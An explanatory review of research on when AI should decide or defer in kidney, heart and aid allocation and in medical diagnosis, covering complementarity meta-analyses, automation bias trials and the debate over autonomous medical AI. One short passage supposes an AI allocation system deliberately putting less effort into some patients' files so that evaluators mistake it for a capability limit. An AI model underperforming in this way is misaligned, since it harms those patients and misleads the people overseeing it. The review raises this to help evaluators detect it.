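*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) separates the two parts in a model of kidney placement. In the United States, an organ procurement organisation offers each kidney to patients in a set order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while offers fail, and in 2023 nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors went unused. To save a kidney that is hard to place, the organisation may skip patients in the official order, which is unfair to them.

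The model predicts the probability *p* that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. A second number, β, is the cost of skipping people unnecessarily, where the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the official order is 1. Keeping to the order is the better choice when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

Pollack and colleagues mainly use a β of 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance falls below it and would leave the official order. If β were 1, the threshold would be one half and the same kidney would stay. The system correctly identified whether a kidney had found an early taker for about 80% of the 21,574 kidneys held back for testing. A better predictor could raise that figure, but it could not show whether β should be 0.5 or 1.

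The system can predict refusals very accurately and still repeat a mistake that doctors have been making for years. Its predictions reflect which kidneys doctors and patients accepted in the past, and they may have been wrong to refuse some of the others. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the system's rules with medical research. The agent suggested considering the opposite action for eight of them, in six cases because kidneys with a recent injury may do better than past refusals imply.

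The system decided 93.5% of the test cases and deferred the other 6.5%, where its simple rules were uncertain or contradicted each other. The plan allows people to decide the deferred cases, but in the test a more complex model decided them and got 70% right. It is unknown whether doctors would have done better.

### How people and language models choose

Researchers could try to treat people's considered judgement as the right answer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to see how people reach such judgements. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained their reasoning. Two of the cases were the same for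 everybody, and both divided the group. One split it 14 to 6. In the other, 12 people chose a patient who had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, and 8 chose a patient who had no dependants and would gain 20.

Some participants added up points for each patient, but many used rules that a simple points system can't express. For some, waiting time mattered only once it reached the range in which people on dialysis often die. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what was relevant while talking, and six were unsure of their judgements. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), other kidney studies have also found "substantial diversity and instability in individual responses".

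This disagreement leaves researchers without an agreed answer to score decisions against. There may still be a right answer, since some of the participants could be mistaken.

In 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 13 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. The paper reports that most wanted a human to make the final decision, though it cites only six people for that view. Participants worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups, and losing the human element. The first two worries depend on how well the AI performs, but the third, a wish for empathy, may not. One participant, by contrast, liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" because then nobody would have to feel guilty. So few interviews can show the range of people's reasons but not how common each one is.

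*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models' answers to dilemmas about kidney allocation with people's answers in earlier studies. One set of 14 dilemmas came from *Indecision Modeling* (2020) and involved patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the set 60 times. The models usually chose the same patient as most people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but several did not when they differed in number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants.

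The models also ranked the considerations differently from people. In another 28 comparisons, 289 people had generally given more weight to youth than to light drinking. Many of the models gave more weight to light drinking, while two models from DeepSeek chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking.

People were much more divided than the models. In the 14 dilemmas, 17% of human responses differed from the most common human choice. For the models, between 0.2% and 6% of responses differed from a model's own most common choice. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the dilemmas, but the models hardly ever did.

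Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with those of a crowd, even though a single person might be just as consistent as the model. They argue that a hospital would use one model for everybody, so its answers would replace those of many different people. That is a good reason to worry about a model with odd priorities. But consistency also means that similar patients get similar treatment, which is desirable in allocation, and a hospital that wanted a lottery for close cases could program one.

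Training on human choices helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on 30 of the 40 and tested them on the rest. Accuracy here means agreement with the person who made the decision, so a model with a perfect score would only reproduce people's disagreements with one another. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When flipping a coin was also an option, it rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

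The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested put justice ahead of the other three principles of medical ethics offered, and they mostly interpreted justice as equal shares. Even if every model agrees on equal shares, someone still has to decide whether a hospital should adopt that principle.

### Setting the weights in advance

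Perhaps people could make the value choice once, in advance, and let the AI apply it to every patient. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried this for heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems rather than compare individual patients. For example, one system might save more years of life, while another might give more transplants to people from poor areas. They argue that people should choose what a system should achieve and let a computer work out how.

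Twenty-six people from academic communities each answered about 40 such questions, and an algorithm used their answers to calculate how much weight they gave to six goals. On average, years of life gained got 37% of the weight and survival on the waiting list 28%. Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match because of their blood type or antibodies, got 10%, but participants disagreed a lot about this goal, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

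Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a system to pursue the average weights and simulated it on American records from April to December 2019:

| Result | Current US policy | Maximising life years | Using the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
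| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The new system achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. The score uses the 26 people's weights, and the current policy scores lower partly because nobody designed it to follow them. Still, the simulation shows that once people have set the weights, we can judge how well a system applies them. A hospital could then run the complementarity test on both human and AI decisions.

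Whoever sets the weights needs the standing to do so, and 26 academics lack it. A legislature could repeat the exercise with a better sample, but other problems would remain. When Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more questions, the weights predicted only 76% of the answers. Language models that also read people's written explanations did no better, so the errors may partly reflect inconsistent answers. People could also weigh only the goals the designers had chosen. Dependants were not among the six goals, so someone who cared about a patient's young children had no way to say so.

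If different cultures hold different principles, averaging those principles may produce a rule that none of the cultures accepts. To avoid this risk, *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, keeps eight separate sets of weights and combines them according to who is answering.

The design also keeps people involved after the weights are set. The system scores households and puts them in a queue for staff to review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". Staff can veto its suggestions, change the weights and ask why a household ranks where it does. Nowak has reason to be wary of automatic rejection. In Togo, a programme that used phone data to find the poorest households missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. (The best alternative, a means test, would have missed about 37%, but it needed a social registry that Togo did not have.)

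The rule against rejection protects people less than it seems to. Humanitarian appeals in 2025 raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. If an agency can help only 250 of 1,000 households and its staff start at the top of the queue, the other 750 get nothing, even though nobody has rejected them. The rule would protect people better if staff also had to review some households below the funding cutoff.

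Nowak recognises that a model of moral judgement can't be checked against known correct answers. He therefore invented a population with known values, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover those values. The model passed all 16 checks, though he says that two of them were weaker than their titles suggest. This shows that the model can find values of the kind he planted, but not that real people have values of that kind. He has not yet trained the model on real data.

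### Matching patients to appointments

When everyone accepts the goal, researchers can test whether people and an algorithm allocate better together than either does alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), 800 online participants assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each round had 20 patients and ten time slots, each with room for up to two people. The goal was for as many patients as possible to turn up. An algorithm first placed the patients for whom its confidence was highest, and a participant then had two minutes to place the rest. Participants could not see or change the algorithm's placements.

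The researchers varied how many patients the algorithm left to people. Results were best when the algorithm placed 2 patients and people placed the other 18, better than either the algorithm or people achieved alone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that placing all 20 was more than many people could manage in the time allowed. The most skilled 40% of participants did best with no algorithm, while the middle 20% did best when they placed 15.

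This is complementarity, but the experiment's design gave participants their advantage. They saw accurate estimates of how likely each patient was to attend each slot, while the algorithm had only inaccurate ones. With the accurate estimates, the algorithm could have calculated the best schedule by itself. The experiment therefore provides good support for using people's knowledge in the decision, but weaker support for letting them make it. It also left out the hardest part of allocation, choosing who goes without, because every patient got an appointment.

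### What an average score can miss

Agreement on the goal does not remove every difficulty. Ferrario and colleagues identify four weaknesses in complementarity as a standard for human-AI decisions.

Critics of research on human-AI teams think its theoretical basis is thin. A passing score doesn't show how disagreements between the person and the AI were resolved. Researchers have borrowed a general model of how inputs become outputs, but it fits so many technologies that it explains little about AI. Without a better explanation, a hospital has little reason to expect a result from one ward to hold in another.

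Another weakness is that researchers can measure complementarity only afterwards, because they need the true outcome of each case and a record of what the human, the AI and the team each concluded. A doctor deciding whether to trust the AI about today's patient has none of this. Checking a prediction of five-year survival would take five years, and the hospital might have replaced the AI by then.

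Complementarity also measures only relative accuracy. A human-AI team can meet the standard while performing poorly, as long as the human and the AI each do worse alone. The standard also leaves out whether the process is fair, whether someone is accountable, and how much extra work staff must do to monitor the AI.

Finally, the standard ignores how large a gain is and how much time it takes. A team that gets one more case right in a thousand passes, and so does a team that gets a hundred more right. If a specialist spends five minutes on each of the thousand cases, that one extra correct decision takes 83 hours of her time. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, not as the whole standard. They point out that nobody can outperform a perfect AI, so a doctor who followed one would fail the test while making no mistakes.

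An average gain can also hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients don't speak the doctors' language. The AI alone misdiagnoses 10% of patients whether or not they speak the language, and the doctors alone misdiagnose 12%, for totals of 100 and 120 errors. Working together, they misdiagnose only 6% of the 900 patients who can explain their symptoms, or 54 people. But the doctors often misunderstand the other 100 and overrule the AI when it is right, so the team misdiagnoses 25 of them. The team makes fewer errors overall, 79, than either the AI or the doctors alone, even though its error rate for the smaller group is more than twice as high as either's.

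Similarly, in the heart simulation, the policy that maximised life years more than doubled the years gained per heart but lowered the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients from 58.5% to 56.2%. Reporting results for each group would reveal such losses, provided that someone had defined the group and it contained enough patients to measure.

Rare failures are harder to find. If a system makes a disastrous decision once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including none. Researchers would need roughly 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single disaster would also barely change the system's average accuracy.

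A trial also provides little evidence about conditions it did not include. Pollack and colleagues left out kidney data from 2020 to 2022 because COVID-19 had disrupted transplants. This makes sense for studying normal conditions, but their results can't show how the system would perform during another pandemic. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether a team's advantage survives an update to the AI.

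An AI allocation system might also put less effort into certain patients' files, and evaluators might mistake the effect on its overall score for an ordinary limit on its ability. To notice the difference, they would have to compare its work on those files with its work on matched files from other patients.

These problems are reasons for human oversight, but not necessarily for having a human decide every case. Suppose a doctor reviews all 10,000 decisions and catches the one disastrous one. If she also wrongly overrules one good decision in every 1,000, she introduces ten errors to prevent one. Her review is worthwhile only if the disaster is worse than ten ordinary mistakes, which it may well be. But a hospital might catch more failures, with fewer errors introduced, by having people monitor results for each group, test the system under unusual conditions and switch it off if something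 looks wrong. They would need authority over the system, but not over each patient's case.

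## Controlled experiments with humans, AI and both together

Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments testing whether a human and an AI together perform better than either alone. In nearly all of them the AI advises and a human decides, so there is fairly good evidence about that arrangement but much less about an AI that decides with a human's help.

### The record up to mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. To put the tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by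 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
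| Against the better of the two, choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better of the two, creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people and AI together did much better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain when humans were better, but this is less impressive than it looks, because any improvement on the humans' own performance was enough to pass the complementarity test. The loss when the AI was better matters more for final authority, since hardly anyone proposes handing a decision to an AI that is worse than the people who make it now.

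One experiment in the collection used the same setup for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

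Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the collection. So where the AI was stronger, people with the final say tended to introduce more errors than they corrected. Dividing the task between people and AI in advance might make better use of people's knowledge, but only three of the experiments tried this. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps or harms performance.

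Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people an AI's explanations or its confidence, although designers often hope that these will help people use the AI better.

The average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court, because results varied far more between experiments than chance could explain, and researchers may have picked tasks that don't resemble real uses. The collection also stops in June 2023, when the language models that doctors now consult were new or did not exist. If the pattern still holds, though, better AI would make losses more common, because the AI would outperform the human more often.

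### Whether people could learn

Most participants in these experiments never found out whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed what chance people had to learn in all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

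That could matter a great deal, because people can hardly learn when they are right to disagree with a strong AI unless they see the outcomes.

In the studies without feedback, people with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* of −0.17), while in those with feedback they tended to do slightly better (0.12). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps an explanation helps only people who can learn which kinds of explanation go with right answers, and otherwise just makes the AI more persuasive.

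This evidence is correlational because no study in the collection randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such features, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

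People might also learn from experience without reaching complementarity. In three studies with data on each case, people came to follow a better AI more closely over time when they had informative signals to learn from. To do better than the AI, they would also have to learn where it fails. That is often difficult in real work, because people learn the outcomes late or never. For example, most conditions that doctors look for on a chest X-ray have no definitive test.

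### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

In one of the most careful experiments on experts, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, estimated each patient's probability of having various conditions, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

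The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers used a two-by-two design to vary whether radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one with herself:

- 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions.
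- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget what the AI had predicted.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

There was no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. The specialists saw both the X-ray and the history, and a patient counted as having a condition if the average probability they gave was above 50%.

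The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by about 4%.

Seeing the AI's predictions did change the radiologists' judgments, shrinking the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but it made the radiologists worse when the AI's probability was in the middle, and the two effects cancelled out. The advice also tended to hurt radiologists who would otherwise have been confident that the patient was fine.

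Agarwal and colleagues modeled how the radiologists revised their estimates and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also double-counted, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. Giving good evidence too little weight reduces its benefit but can't make a radiologist do worse than she would without it, so double-counting is the more likely reason that the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. Double-counting can even lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it.

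Better use of the AI would have brought limited gains in accuracy. On a common measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85. A formula that optimally combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, given how radiologists actually behave and what their time costs. If missing a cloudy area costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If missing one is very costly, a radiologist should decide about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, this division reduces the cost of errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. Only a small share of cases should go to a radiologist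 with the AI's help, although most hospitals would use such a system that way.

Distrust or laziness doesn't easily explain these results. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. A better objection is that the AI was a research model from 2019 that could read only images. A system that also read the clinical history might remove much of the radiologists' advantage, and so the reason for leaving them half the cases. But radiologists with proper training might learn to stop double-counting. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to generative AI, which can discuss a case instead of only giving a number.

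### Doctors with language models

The best-known early test of a chatbot in diagnosis is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, some with a language model and their usual resources, and the others with only their usual resources (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the scores as 76% with the model, GPT-4, and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

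One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore designed a version of GPT-4 to work with doctors. The doctor and the model were meant to analyse the case independently. The model then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both sets of reasoning and invited discussion. Seventy American clinicians used it on the cases from Goh and colleagues' study, and two doctors graded the answers without knowing their source.

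Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and 82% if they saw it afterwards. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract, but 87% according to the results section. The higher figure looks like the median, reported as 89.5%, so 87% is probably the fairer comparison. Either way, the difference between the AI and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

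That is much better than the 2024 result, and it suggests that the way doctors and AI work together matters. It doesn't show that the clinicians matched the AI, because a trial this small could easily miss a gap of several points. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the AI's own score came from only 30 answers, five for each case. The AI alone had the highest average, so there is no sign of complementarity, and this score by itself gives a hospital no reason to add the clinician.

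When the model gave a second opinion, the clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the advice sometimes led them away from better answers. The doctors' views also influenced the model. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but in 48% of a sample of second-opinion cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with only 3% of cases when it answered first. A doctor who asks such a system for a second opinion may partly be getting her own opinion back, and if she takes this as confirmation, she makes the same mistake as the radiologists.

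All of these doctors read written cases in which the facts had already been gathered. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, instead had an AI make suggestions aloud while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The paper argues that the value of such a tool depends on how it fits into the physician's reasoning as well as on how capable it is. It also reports signs that physicians relied on the AI too much.

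### When the AI is wrong

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an AI's output without enough scrutiny, makes people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, and catching them is the usual reason given for leaving the final say to a human.

To measure automation bias, Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in AI advice. Their 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids,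 weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The recommendation suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited the result of a test that did not appear in the case.

Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Half of the second group's advice was still sound, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores by about twice that much in the cases where it was given.

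The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. A 2023 study of acute respiratory failure made that comparison. Bihorac reports that its 457 American clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate with systematically biased AI predictions than unaided. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, letting physicians read a language model's reasoning also did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

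These experiments show that people often miss an AI's mistakes, but not how much harm this causes in practice, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the recommendations that one group saw. If bad advice lowers the score by 28 points in each affected case, a system that gives it in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. Doctors might be less alert to errors that rare, so each error could lower the score by more. Automation bias is therefore quite a strong argument against relying on a doctor's approval to make an inaccurate AI safe, but a weak one against letting doctors consult an accurate AI.

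Warnings can help physicians who use AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

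The paper describes this as a way to preserve clinical judgement, but the traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models. The result may be due at least as much to using four AI systems instead of one as to physicians becoming more careful. Software could use the same ratings to withhold a doubtful recommendation or send the case to a specialist. The abstract gives no score for the AI systems without the physicians, so it is unclear how much the physicians' judgement added.

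### Telling doctors that they are responsible

Doctors might check an AI more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the decision. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians in China, divided into four equal groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own answer if the two disagreed.

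| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appear when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Reminders at the moment of disagreement produced a gain of 12.5 points, and the confidence of physicians who received them matched their accuracy much better. The apparent harm from shared responsibility could have been due to chance, but physicians in that group were clearly worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

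The gain from reminders is promising but needs to be replicated. All four groups started about equally accurate, so the differences arose when physicians revised their answers. But the shared-responsibility group saw advice from the same AI as the reminder group and revised about as often, yet its final accuracy was 22 points lower. Either the reminders made physicians much better at choosing *when* to revise, or chance had a large effect in groups of 24. The physicians also knew which rules applied to them, and reading a statement on a screen is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit.

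Liu and Wu don't report how GPT-5.2 scored by itself. If it was right in nine of the ten cases, even the best group would have done better by copying its answers. Without that score, the trial shows how physicians who have the final say can perform better, but it can't show whether physicians should have the final say.

### The dispute over supervised AI in medicine

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues take the argument against human supervision further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine, including questioning patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that keeping a human to correct the AI's errors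 will probably make its performance worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the studies they cite, including these:

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged the results rated a Google system called AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for human doctors.
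- OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. A group of 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19% lower cost per case.
- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

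Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. The physicians in the Microsoft study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, conditions that no hospital would impose. The insulin trial is more convincing because it involved real patients, but part of the benefit may have come from more frequent adjustments. Above all, AI beating doctors who work alone is not evidence that supervision makes the AI worse.

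The essay bases that claim on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The essay offers two reasons. One is *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgement. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their skill.

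The essay also compares medicine with chess, where strong human players once improved on a computer's moves but, by 2017, computers alone were beating the best teams of humans and computers. The comparison is only partly useful because a chess computer has complete information about the board, whereas a medical AI may lack information that a doctor notices, such as a patient's unrecorded confusion or fear.

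The experiments broadly support the essay's argument. When AI was clearly better, people with the final say usually made its results worse, and the 2026 trial of GPT-4 found no benefit from adding the clinician. But the meta-analysis covers older systems and people who mostly had no chance to learn, and a better way of working together narrowed the gap considerably between 2024 and 2026. There is also little evidence on doctors who only supply findings or decide the cases that the AI sends them.

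The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found physicians doing as well as AI or better, and that language models can still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests. Autonomous robots also cannot yet perform surgery or interventional radiology, or deliver babies. Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check their choice of studies, though it doesn't make the studies wrong.

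John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, questioned that choice. According to a *Wired* report that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), he objected that some of the cited studies were simulations and that some contradicted the essay. His example was a study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that the essay was a prediction about four years ahead. This is a fair answer to complaints about current systems, but it means that no experiment can yet confirm the claim. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, similarly notes that most comparisons of physicians and AI rely on simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

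The physician Robert Wachter gave a more sympathetic reply. He agrees that AI given a tidy set of facts will often do better than doctors, and that doctors who step in may sometimes hinder it. But patients often don't know which facts matter, and he thinks doctors provide much that studies of diagnosis leave out. He compares them to doormen, whose full value might become clear only after they were replaced.

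An Oxford study found that AI did much worse when ordinary people described a case to it than when it received a written summary. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become a bad headache. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the AMIE study, where the patients were actors describing illnesses they did not have.

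Their better evidence is a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made worse recommendations than the AI had. These visits are much closer to practice than written cases, so the result counts against the view that AI does well only with tidy facts. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study may not show what happens when a physician carefully checks them. It also measured the quality of recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

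Other doctors disagreed about how much to infer. Prasad thought it entirely possible that AI alone would make many medical decisions better than most doctors, and was surprised that anyone would deny it. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urged caution because of medicine's long experience with trying to improve care.

Some objections to giving AI the final say do not depend on its accuracy, so these experiments could not refute them. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. (Rodman also co-authored the trial that built a collaborative version of GPT-4.) They argue that clinicians must still be accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot take on the responsibilities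 of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome.

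## Field evidence from courts, child protection and clinics

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It is the main obstacle to testing AI on real decisions. Laboratory experiments avoid it by using cases with known answers.

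The problem is most serious when a person and an algorithm disagree. Suppose a judge jails 200 defendants, and an algorithm would have released 90 of them. Counting the algorithm's errors would require knowing how many of those 90 would have missed their trials. Released defendants with similar records are a poor guide, because the judge may have jailed the 90 for reasons missing from the records, such as a threat made in court. Similarly, an agency that investigates a family can't observe what would have happened to the children without the investigation.

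The resulting uncertainty can be very large. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked how many bail judges in a large American city did worse than the algorithm that advised them. The answer ranges from 0% to 98% of the judges, depending on whether the jailed defendants are assumed to have all behaved well or all behaved badly if released. Researchers get better answers when defendants are randomly assigned to judges, or when a random subset of cases comes with an algorithm's advice.

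### Simulated release rules

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 900, and another 1,000 to a strict judge, who releases 800. The two groups should be similar. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as if she had jailed them too. They know how the remaining 800 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 800. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 missed their trials, it chose better than the strict judge.

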